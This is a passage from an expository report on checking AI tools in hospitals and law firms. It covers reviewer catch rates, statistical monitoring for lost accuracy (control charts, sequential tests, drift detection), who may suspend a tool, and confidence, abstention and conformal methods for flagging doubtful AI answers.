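The drop in the catch rate is an assumption with some support. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students about how thoroughly they check AI output. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. If people check because they have run into errors before, they may check less as errors become rare. But the students rated themselves at a single point in time, so the survey can't show that the bad experiences made them more careful.

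### Reviews designed to catch errors

In fairness to human review, most of these experiments gave reviewers little help, and some reviews work well. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces a wrong word that looks out of place, so reviewers may do less well with a language model's polished text.

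One way to improve a review is to have the professional reach a conclusion before seeing the AI's. The AI then can't shape the first reading, though it can still influence the final decision. Chanda and colleagues used this order, and their physicians still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. Because the first answers were on record, the researchers could see every reversal. A hospital that kept such a record could send disagreements between the doctor and the AI to a second doctor. However, the professional has to do the whole job first, which removes much of the time saved by using the AI.

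Another approach is to direct attention to the doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases, with planted errors in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it's unclear which one helped. The traffic light would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

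A hospital could adapt the method of the two trials with planted errors to measure its reviewers at work. It would insert known errors into a small share of drafts, count how many the doctors correct, and remove the rest before they reach a patient's record. If doctors caught 35 of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, give or take 13 points. The estimate would be too high if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones. The trials used planted errors only to test performance, so it is uncertain whether they would also make doctors more careful in daily work.

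Audits can find errors that the first reviewer missed, if someone else does the checking. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors audited a random selection of their own notes, which can't reveal errors they overlook both times. A separate auditor with the recording could also find those errors.

Such an audit has to be large. In the two-month pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians evaluated 356 of the 7,545 notes the tool drafted. If an auditor checked a random sample of 356 finished notes and never missed an error, the chance of finding none would be about 12% with the older tool in the example above, where 0.6% of notes contain an escaped error, and 57% with the better tool.

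## Monitoring a deployed system for loss of accuracy

A hospital has to pool many cases and compare them with an earlier period to see whether a tool that used to miss 20% of sepsis cases now misses 30%. The most direct comparison uses labels, which are the confirmed answers for past cases, such as whether each patient developed sepsis. Without labels, a hospital or law firm has to look for indirect signs of lost accuracy, which appear sooner but are harder to interpret.

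Researchers have proposed many monitoring methods but tried few in practice. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 39 sources in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, and only nine reported that anyone had tested or used the method in a clinic. The one official guideline they found seemed to assume that labels were easy to get.

### Shadow mode

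Monitoring requires a baseline, and a hospital can get a good one by first running the tool in shadow mode, with its output hidden from staff. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for predicting sepsis after abdominal surgery, explains that this phase can test whether data arrive in time, how many alerts staff would face and how accurate the predictions are before the tool influences care. The labels are also easier to interpret, because nobody has treated a patient in response to an alert.

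When the developer issues an update, the hospital can run the new version in shadow mode alongside the old one. Both versions then score the same patients, so a difference in accuracy must come from the software. But a shadow phase can't show how staff will respond to alerts, and its results cover only the months in which it ran.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a sepsis model had a sensitivity of 0.80 in shadow mode, and the hospital wants to know whether it has fallen to 0.70. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The number of patients with confirmed sepsis it needs is:

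n = [1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.70 × 0.30)]² / (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 109

On the normal curve, 1.645 and 0.842 are the points for the 5% and the 80%. If 3.3% of admissions involve sepsis, the hospital has to wait for about 3,300 admissions, which takes about four months at 10,000 admissions a year.

Smaller losses take much longer to detect. Detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 requires about 420 patients with sepsis, or 12,700 admissions. The formula treats the baseline of 0.80 as exact. If the hospital estimated that baseline from a sample the same size as the monitoring sample, it needs about 230 patients with sepsis in each sample to detect the fall to 0.70.

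Loss of accuracy takes longest to detect in minority patient groups. If a group makes up a tenth of admissions, the same hospital needs more than three years to detect a fall to 0.70 within that group, and the overall figure may not show the fall in the meantime. Only three of the sources that Andersen and colleagues reviewed described any monitoring of separate patient groups.

The 109 patients must include those for whom the model gave no alert. A hospital that follows up only patients with alerts can calculate the positive predictive value but learns nothing about missed cases. The positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, so one method in the review divides it by prevalence before comparing periods.

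### Control charts

A hospital can use control charts to track a system's accuracy as labels come in, rather than waiting four months for a single test. Factories have long used these charts to monitor their processes.

The simplest control chart, the Shewhart chart, plots each month's result and triggers an alarm if a point lies too far from the baseline, usually more than three standard deviations. It works well for sudden, large changes. The hospital in the example has only about 27 patients with sepsis a month, so the monthly sensitivity varies widely by chance alone, and the lower limit is 0.57. If the model's true sensitivity dropped to 0.70, most months would still fall within the limits.

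A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the evidence over from one patient to the next. After each confirmed case of sepsis, the hospital updates a running score S:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

Here w is +3 if the model missed the patient and −1 if it caught the patient. Starting from zero, the sequence caught, missed, missed, caught gives scores of 0, 3, 6 and 5. The weights reflect how strongly each result suggests a fall in sensitivity. A miss is 1.5 times as likely at a sensitivity of 0.70 as at 0.80, and a catch is 0.875 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.41 and −0.13, which are in a ratio of roughly 3 to −1.

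While the sensitivity stays at 0.80, the weights average −0.2 per patient, so the score keeps returning to zero. If it falls to 0.70, they average +0.2 and the score climbs. If the hospital sets the alarm at 20 points, it will detect the fall after about 70 patients with sepsis on average, or two and a half months. This threshold will also cause a false alarm about once in every 550 such patients, or every 20 months here. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

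### Repeated looks at the data

An ordinary 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. If the hospital tests each month's data separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If it instead tests all the data collected so far each month, that chance grows more slowly, but it keeps growing for as long as the testing continues.

A sequential test avoids this by limiting the chance of a false alarm across all the checks combined. One version starts with the number 1, multiplies it by 1.5 after each missed patient and multiplies it by 0.875 after each patient caught. If the sensitivity is still 0.80, the average multiplier is 1 (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875), so the number does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. A hospital that raises an alarm when the number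 reaches 20 can therefore check after every patient and keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

If the sensitivity was 0.70 from the start, this test takes about 110 patients on average to raise an alarm. It takes longer if sensitivity falls late, because years of good results push its running value close to zero, which must then rise further to trigger an alarm. The CUSUM's value cannot drop below a set floor, so it reacts faster to a late fall, but it will eventually give a false alarm.

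Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with statistical tests that have known error rates. They also want each hospital to decide beforehand how large a loss of accuracy must be to matter. This is sensible, because a big hospital will collect enough data to detect losses too small to affect patients.

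### Tests on inputs and outputs

A hospital without recent labels can still check whether the tool's inputs or outputs have changed. It measures the difference between a recent sample and a reference sample from a period when the tool worked well. It must then test whether chance could explain a difference of that size.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) monitored software that reads chest X-rays by comparing 200 reference images with 200 others. They then pooled all 400 images and randomly divided them into two new groups 999 times. The monitor raised an alarm if almost none of these random divisions produced a difference as large as the original one, since chance was then an unlikely explanation.

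The simplest tests for changes in input data check one input at a time, such as age or temperature, so they can miss a change in how inputs occur together. Running many of these tests also produces more false alarms. A hospital that tests 50 inputs at the 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms in every round, even if nothing has changed.

Output monitoring is easier to set up, since a hospital needs only the scores or alerts. Andersen and colleagues reviewed sources that describe tracking figures such as the number of predictions and the average predicted risk per week. At Michigan in April 2020, a daily chart of alerts would have shown the rise that the nurses complained about, and would have shown a fall just as clearly.

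These simple counts are particularly good at exposing software faults. For example, when a data feed breaks and software fills the gaps with a normal value, that value suddenly appears in far more records than usual.

### Disagreement between versions of a model

A change in the inputs matters only if it makes the model less accurate. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to detect only harmful changes with a method they call D3M. It rests on the idea that several models trained on the same data will agree about familiar cases, but diverge about cases unlike those in the data. The method has three steps:

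1. **Train.** The developer trains the model so that its last layer has a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. The model's official prediction is the average over this range.
2. **Calibrate.** The developer takes a batch of familiar cases that the model did not train on and draws many variants of the model from the range. For each variant, the developer records the share of cases on which it disagrees with the official prediction, and keeps the highest share. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
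3. **Deploy.** The hospital calculates the same figure for a batch of recent patients. If it is higher than, say, 90% of the normal values, the monitor raises an alarm.

The researchers tested D3M on three public datasets where the models were known to perform worse, with a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. On microscope images of lymph nodes from different hospitals, it detected the drop in performance in 89% of tests with batches of 10 images and 99% with batches of 50. On heart disease records, the figures were 38% and 69%, and they varied widely between runs. Detectron, an older method, reached 82% on the heart records with batches of 50, but it needs the original training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep.

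Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict which patients in general internal medicine would die within 14 days. They trained a model on patients from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year. The model's accuracy hardly changed, and D3M correctly did not signal a problem, with fewer false alarms than the methods they compared it with. They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on growing shares of patients from other age groups. Accuracy fell clearly, and D3M and all the other methods detected the drop. The hospital results are therefore better evidence that D3M avoids false alarms than that it finds problems other methods miss.

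A hospital can't easily add D3M to a product it has bought, because the method needs access to the model's last layer. Small batches give quicker but noisier warnings, which the researchers caution could contribute to alert fatigue.

### Monitoring tools that write text

A clinical note or a legal answer has no single score to plot, so an organisation has to judge whether the text is right. It can do this in three ways, which work best together.

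The most trustworthy method is for experts to check a random sample of outputs against the source. Complaints are not a substitute, because users report only the errors they notice. Suppose 2% of notes normally contain a serious error, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It would need to review about 390 notes. If the reviewer listens to a 15-minute recording for each one, that takes almost 100 hours.

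An easier check is to run the same test cases every day and compare the answers with those from earlier days. Because the cases never change, a change in the answers points to a change in the tool. This is useful when a provider may update a model without telling its customers. In a study cited by Guan and colleagues, GPT-4 chose a different answer to 25.5% of the questions on a radiology exam when researchers repeated it after several months.

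A language model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has updated it, and a different answer isn't always worse. A firm should run each test case several times at the start to learn how much variation is normal. A law firm must also revise its expected answers when the law changes. Fixed test cases can't show how well the tool handles new kinds of patients or questions. If results on the test cases hold steady while experts rate the tool's work lower, the likely cause is a change in the work users bring to it.

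The third way is to have a second language model grade every output. This is fast, but the grader makes mistakes too. Suppose 2% of notes contain a serious error, and the grader flags 80% of the bad notes and 5% of the good ones. For 1,000 notes, these hypothetical rates give:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notes with a serious error** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Good notes** | 49 | 931 | 980 |
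| **Total** | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The grader flags 6.5% of notes, more than three times the true error rate, and three-quarters of its flags are wrong. A hospital that knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

True error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

The correction is fragile. If the true error rate doubled to 4%, the share of notes flagged would rise only from 6.5% to 8%. It would rise by the same amount if the notes stayed just as accurate but the grader's false-flag rate went from 5% to 6.5%. To tell these cases apart, experts have to recheck the grader regularly on a sample of both the notes it passed and the notes it flagged.

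### Drift without harm and harm without drift

A monitor that checks only a model's inputs can detect a real change in the data that does not make the model less accurate. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 arrived at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A model checked the images for 14 conditions. A drift detector that used both the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave after a delay, but the model's average AUROC stayed about the same throughout.

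This doesn't prove that the model was safe during the pandemic, because a model can stay accurate on 14 familiar conditions and still be unable to identify a new disease such as COVID-19. The average also hides changes in its parts. When the researchers artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the overall measures changed by less than 3%, but accuracy for individual conditions changed more.

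The detector's sensitivity depended on which patients became more common. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those over 65, and Kore and colleagues could not explain why. Sensitivity also depended on sample size. When they raised the share of male patients, the detector never came close to raising an alarm with 500 X-rays. With 4,000, which a small clinic may need months to take, it raised one only after a 40% increase.

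Badea and colleagues separated drift from harm more strictly. They altered the features that an image-reading model calculates internally without changing any of its outputs, so a doctor would have seen no difference. A monitor of those features still raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When they altered the images themselves, for example by blurring them, the feature monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations and the output monitor for 52%.

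No single signal predicted every kind of harm. A shift in the average predicted probability best predicted how much the model's probabilities would worsen, but the internal features better predicted loss of AUROC. Both image readers had also failed the study's minimum standard of accuracy, so these results concern the monitors, and a hospital can't use them to predict how its own software would behave.

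The opposite problem, a loss of accuracy that monitoring misses, is more serious. Concept drift can leave both inputs and outputs unchanged, as when a new treatment lowers the risk for patients with the same readings. Tests on inputs, tests on outputs and D3M depend only on the inputs and the model, so none of them can detect this change, which can be detected only with labels.

| | Labels | Tests on inputs | Tests on outputs | Fixed test cases |
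|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New mix of patients, same accuracy** | No alarm | Alarm | Possible alarm | No alarm |
| **Same readings, different risk** | Alarm, but late | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| **Faulty data feed** | Alarm, but late | Likely alarm | Possible alarm | Alarm only if the cases pass through the feed |
| **Provider changes the model** | Alarm if accuracy falls, but late | No alarm | Possible alarm | Likely alarm |

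Kore and colleagues suggest using drift detection to decide when to pay for labels. The hospital runs drift tests continuously and asks experts to label a batch of cases when a test raises an alarm. This saves money, but a hospital that labels cases only after an alarm will never find the harm in the table's second row, so it also needs a small, steady supply of labels.

### Labels that come late or never

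A prediction that a patient will die within 30 days can't be checked until the 30 days have passed, unless the patient dies sooner. One remedy in the review by Andersen and colleagues is to use deaths within five days as an early stand-in. This allows earlier checks but may miss a loss of accuracy that affects only later deaths.

Labels can also be wrong. Hospitals sometimes generate them automatically from doctors' notes, and Kore and colleagues warn that the same drift that affects the model can affect these labels. If a radiologist trusts the tool and enters its wrong rating in the record, the error is counted as a correct answer, which raises the tool's measured accuracy. Labels for monitoring should therefore come from someone who hasn't seen the tool's output, or from a later test such as a biopsy.

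Most legal work never produces labels showing whether the research was right, because the client settles or the court decides the case on another point. Even a lost case doesn't show that an answer was wrong, since the losing side's research is often accurate. A law firm has to create its own labels by having a lawyer redo a random sample of the research from scratch, which is expensive because the firm can't bill a client for it.

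### Alerts that change the outcome

A good alert leads staff to treat a patient who would otherwise have deteriorated. If the treatment works, the patient stays well, and the record shows a false alarm. In this invented example, 100 patients would deteriorate without help, the model flags 80 of them along with 160 others, and treatment prevents half of the deteriorations it flags:

| | Staff don't see the alerts | Staff act on the alerts |
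|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, deteriorated** | 80 | 40 |
| **Flagged, stayed well** | 160 | 200 |
| **Not flagged, deteriorated** | 20 | 20 |
| **Measured sensitivity** | 80% | 67% |
| **Measured positive predictive value** | 33% | 17% |

The model is the same in both columns. If a hospital took its baseline in shadow mode and then switched the alerts on, the measured sensitivity would fall below 0.70 and trigger an alarm on its control chart, because staff acting on the alerts would prevent some of the events the model predicted. More effective responses by staff make the figures look worse. The problem is greatest for outcomes that treatment can prevent, such as cardiac arrest. It hardly affects software that detects fractures, because the fracture is already present when the X-ray is taken.

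Staff can also change the model's inputs. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* gives the example of a model that treats frequent checks of a patient's vital signs as a sign of danger. If an alert leads nurses to check more often, the extra checks can raise the patient's score further.

Retraining the model on such records can do lasting damage. The new version learns from patients who had dangerous readings and survived because of an alert, so it treats those readings as less dangerous than they are. A 2023 simulation, which ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* summarises, used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions to estimate the effect. It covered models that predict death or acute kidney injury in the first five days:

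| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| **A hospital uses a model for predicting death, then retrains it** | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining |
| **A hospital uses a kidney model, then builds a model for predicting death** | The second model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| **A hospital starts to use both models at once** | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

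The second and third results mean that a hospital can't judge each tool separately. A kidney model that prevents kidney injuries also changes who dies, which changes the pattern the other model has to learn. These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on its assumptions about how staff respond to alerts. The wide ranges suggest these assumptions matter a lot.

The researchers recommend that developers simulate their plan for updating a model at each site before they use it. They also want hospitals to record how and when a prediction influenced a decision, because most remedies need this information. With these records, an analyst can compare treated patients with similar untreated ones. But the comparison may still mislead, because doctors treat the patients who worry them most, often for reasons they don't write down.

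Withholding alerts from a random group of patients measures accuracy much more cleanly, because the hospital can see what happens to them without the tool. But it raises an ethical problem, because some of them would be harmed. In the example, the hospital would need 109 patients in this group to deteriorate before it could measure sensitivity. The model would have flagged about 87 of them, and treatment would have spared half of those, so about 44 people would deteriorate because their alerts were withheld.

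Withholding alerts from some patients may be acceptable when nobody knows whether the alerts help, which is the usual justification for a randomised trial. It becomes hard to defend once a trial has shown a benefit. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models* cites preliminary results from a trial of the CONCERN early warning system, in which mortality was 35.6% lower with the system. If that result holds up, no hospital should withhold those warnings just to keep their effects out of its accuracy statistics. It could instead withhold alerts only from patients near the alert threshold, where the benefit is least certain, although it would then learn little about the patients at highest risk.

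### Monitors that fail with the system

A monitor can also break, and the tool it monitors then often appears to be working well. Bajaj calls a failure "evaluation-blind" if no existing measurement reveals it, and distinguishes two forms. In the first, a known check could have detected the failure, but nobody installed it. In the second, no check on the available data could reveal the failure, so the organisation needs a new kind of evidence, such as expert review.

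One of the paper's examples comes from TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. A programming mistake made part of the training calculation wrong, but the usual measures of progress kept improving, so watching them would not have revealed it. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with the published specification for the method.

Bajaj classified five of the 36 public incidents as failures of the evaluation itself. These took a median of 720 hours to detect, compared with two hours for failures of infrastructure such as servers. The size of the gap is uncertain because five incidents is a small sample and Bajaj assigned the categories. But one would expect a gap, since a server failure usually produces an error message.

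Monitoring systems can also fail silently. If a hospital's monitor reads from the same faulty data feed as the tool it checks, it may count an invented normal value as a real one. If a law firm uses one provider's model both to write answers and to grade them, a single update can make the answers worse and its grading more lenient. A dashboard that has stopped updating may keep showing last month's good results.

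Hospitals and law firms should keep the monitor separate from the system it checks, and should test it. A hospital can compare a few records each week with the laboratory's own results, and a firm can choose a grader from a different provider. Either can feed the monitor a batch of known errors and check whether it raises an alarm. The monitor should also send a message every day, even when it finds no problems, so that a missing message serves as a warning.

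### How many organisations monitor their tools

Most American hospitals that use predictive models say they monitor them, but many monitor only some of them. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey that 2,174 hospitals answered. Among those that used predictive models, 53% monitored most or all of them after deployment. About 66% had checked most or all of their models for accuracy on their own patients, and 53% had checked them for bias. A third did none of these three things for most of their models.

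These figures probably overstate how much monitoring hospitals do. The hospitals reported the figures themselves, about half of those invited did not reply, and the answers don't show whether "monitoring" meant a control chart or an occasional meeting. Hospitals have also adopted generative AI, which is harder to monitor, and nearly a third of all hospitals in the survey already used it in their record systems. Based on the published percentages, about 23% of the generative AI users that also had predictive models did not consistently carry out any of the three checks on those older, simpler tools.

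Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that developers had planned surveillance after deployment for only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the head of ECRI, a non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology, announced a contract with the FDA to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. He gave no timetable, and ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part.

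It is much less clear how many law firms monitor their tools. A lawyer who checks the citations in a brief can catch errors in that brief, but the firm learns the tool's error rate only if someone records and counts the results.

### Who may suspend a tool

An alarm is useful only if someone has the power to act on it. Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, urged hospitals to decide who has that power before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management lists three decisions that someone must be responsible for: overriding a single output, suspending the tool across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. It makes sense to assign them to different people. A nurse must be able to override an alert at once, but the decision to restart the tool should go to someone who has seen evidence that the fault is gone and who isn't responsible for the tool's budget.

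The thresholds should also exist before the first alarm, because a committee that sets them afterwards will be tempted to explain the alarm away. For medical triage and legal filings, Bajaj proposes a limit of one failure per 1,000 requests, with serious failures counting two or three times. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000, experts would have to review about 3,000 outputs and find no failures.

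Drift in the inputs alone is a reason to label some cases, not to switch the tool off, but a confirmed fall in sensitivity may justify suspending it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest logging alarms for a governance committee, which could then order a deeper audit, retrain the model or return it to shadow mode. Shadow mode is often the best option because the hospital can keep collecting evidence without exposing patients to the model's errors.

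Before suspending a tool, the hospital should compare it with whatever will replace it. Switching off a sepsis model whose detection rate has fallen to 70% of cases would still harm patients if nurses without it would recognise only 60% in time. The shadow phase before launch can provide this comparison, since it shows how many cases staff recognised without seeing the alerts.

That figure also goes out of date. Nurses who have relied on alerts for three years may no longer screen patients by hand as carefully, and new staff may never have learned to. A hospital can check for this by practising the fallback on one ward for a day, with the model running in the background and a doctor watching its alerts in case the staff miss someone.

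## Systems that signal low confidence or decline to answer

A hospital can learn from monitoring that a tool misses more patients than it did last year, but not which of today's results are wrong. To warn a doctor about individual results, the tool has to mark answers as doubtful or abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Either signal keeps a wrong answer from becoming a silent failure. The difficulty is finding a measure of doubt that is high for wrong answers and low for right ones.

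### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a tool answers only if its confidence is above a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trace the idea to work by Chow in 1957. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two main measures, coverage (the share of cases the tool answers) and selective risk (the error rate among those answers).

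Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 60 of them are among the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest. If it abstains on those 200, the result is:

| | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answered** | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| **Passed to a person** | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The tool now answers 80% of cases, and the error rate among its answers halves from 10% to 5%. But 40 of those answers are still wrong and carry no warning, and staff have to work through 140 cases that the tool would have got right. The gain depends entirely on how well the confidence measure predicts accuracy. If the two were unrelated, the 200 declined cases would contain about 20 errors, and the error rate among the rest would stay at 10%.

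A hospital can set the threshold by choosing the highest error rate it will accept and letting the tool answer as many cases as that allows. Or it can start from the number of cases its staff can take over and accept the error rate that results.

An error rate measured on past cases is only an estimate. If a system makes 40 errors in 800 answers (5%) with a threshold fixed beforehand, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 6.5%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) built this uncertainty into the choice of threshold. On a large set of everyday photographs, its method guaranteed with 99.9% probability an error rate of no more than 2%, while answering almost 60% of the cases. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's top five.

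### Conformal prediction

A tool can also respond to doubt by giving more than one answer. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding which answers to include, so that the right one is among them at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. The hospital takes cases with confirmed answers that the model did not train on. It gives each one a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model did badly on that case.
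2. It sorts the scores and picks a cut-off. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that this is 0.80.
3. For each new patient, the tool lists every diagnosis whose score would be 0.80 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

If the model gives a skin lesion a 70% probability of being a harmless mole, 25% of being a melanoma and 5% of being something else, the tool lists both mole and melanoma. A doctor who would otherwise have seen only "mole" learns that the model has not ruled out melanoma. If the probability of a mole is 93%, the tool lists only "mole".

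The method works because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 99 earlier ones, so the patient's score has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90 of the 100 possible ranks. This holds for any model, although a poor one has to produce long lists to reach the target.

Conformal prediction guarantees that its lists of possible diagnoses will include the right one at a set rate across all patients, but not within each group of patients. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the method on images of seven skin conditions. The lists met the overall target, but they included the right diagnosis more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often than promised for melanoma, where a missed diagnosis does more harm.

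Conformal prediction also doesn't limit the error rate among definite answers. Mehrtens and colleagues give an example with two possible diagnoses and a target of including the correct one for 90% of patients. A tool could meet the target with 80% correct definite answers, 10% wrong ones and 10% lists that name both diagnoses. It could also meet it by naming both diagnoses for 90% of patients and giving the other 10% a wrong definite answer, in which case every definite answer would be wrong. A hospital that wants to trust the definite answers should therefore use selective prediction.

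### When the patients change

The ranking argument does not hold if new patients differ from the earlier ones, so the guarantee can fail under drift, when staff most need a warning. Mehrtens and colleagues trained software to find tumours on microscope slides from three clinics. The guarantee failed on slides from two other clinics. It also failed on slides from the original clinics when they changed only the share of images with tumours. Recalculating the cut-off with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the guarantee there, but a hospital would first have to notice the change and pay for the labels.

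*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) gives an extreme example. Eniolade trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease using records from a hospital in India, in which 62.5% of the patients had it, then applied them to 97 patients in Boston, of whom 23.7% had it. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston data, so Eniolade filled them in with typical Indian values. The models' lists of possible answers were meant to include the right one for 90% of patients. They did so for 80% to 98% of the Indian test patients, but for only 21% to 25% of the Boston patients.

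The test was small and deliberately harsh, so it doesn't show how large a loss of accuracy a hospital should expect, but it does show that the loss can be hard to notice. One model gave all 97 Boston patients a definite answer and was right about 23 of them. Since 23 patients had the disease, the model had probably labelled everyone as ill. Another listed no diagnosis for about half of the patients, which staff could at least have taken as a sign of trouble.

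### Inputs unlike the training data

A developer can also check the input before trusting any confidence figure. The simplest check withholds the result if important inputs are missing. This check would have stopped every wrong answer in the Boston test. It could also replace Epic's advice to disregard sepsis scores in the first hour if there is no blood count. Nurses would not need to know that advice if the software showed "not enough data" instead of a score.

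An image model internally calculates a set of numbers to describe each picture. The software can store these numbers for the training images and measure how far a new image's numbers are from the nearest stored ones. If the distance is greater than it is for, say, 99% of familiar images, the tool declines to give a diagnosis. This might catch a disease that was missing from the training data. The check works on a single patient, unlike monitoring of a whole population.

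A system can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. For example, a check for unfamiliar inputs would not flag a rare cancer that looks like a common mole, because the image closely resembles those in the training data.

A stronger warning may not mean greater harm, either. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applied three standard tests for changed data to eight supply-chain tasks from around the COVID-19 pandemic. The tests flagged all eight, but the strength of the warning was almost unrelated to how far the conformal guarantee fell short. Medical data may behave differently, but it is safer to treat a flag as a reason to look at a case than as an estimate of the harm.

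### Measures of confidence for language models

The probability of a whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, is a poor measure of a model's doubt because it also depends on wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability among them, so the probability of each one understates the model's confidence that the answer is Paris. Customers may also lack access to token probabilities, which OpenAI does not release for its reasoning models.

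A user can instead ask the model how confident it is. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested this on older models, such as GPT-4o mini, that were explaining radiology reports. It found almost no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy, and the models expressed high confidence in 88% of their worst errors.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, had a similar problem with legal questions. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked it to choose the correct holding, or legal ruling, from a list and state its confidence. When the list contained no correct holding, the model still picked a holding in 60% of the items, with an average confidence of 91%. Treating any answer below 90% confidence as an abstention removed many of these wrong picks, but finding that threshold required labelled cases. A user who read "91%" as the chance that the answer was correct would be badly misled.

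Part of the overconfidence comes from how chat models handle their own text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to the same answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it made the stated confidence more accurate. Developers can do this without retraining the model.

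The third measure is agreement. If a model answers the same question differently each time, at least some of the answers are wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a number. They had a model answer a question ten times and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. They then calculated the entropy of the groups:

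H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar one. If six of the ten answers named one mutation and four named the other, H would be 0.67.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. The method does not depend on the models tested, which are now old. For a longer text, such as a clinical note, the software has to split it into claims and question the model about each one, which multiplies the computation required.

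### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy detects only arbitrary errors, which vary when the model is asked the same question again. A model that learned a false fact in training may repeat it ten times out of ten, and the semantic entropy is then 0, as it would be for a consistently correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't help with these consistent errors.

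Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question. They collected eight answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to each question in a set based on medical licensing exams. All eight agreed immediately on 59% of the questions, and 100 of these 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A larger model would probably do better, but *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that confidence based on agreement was also too high for larger models, including OpenAI's o1.

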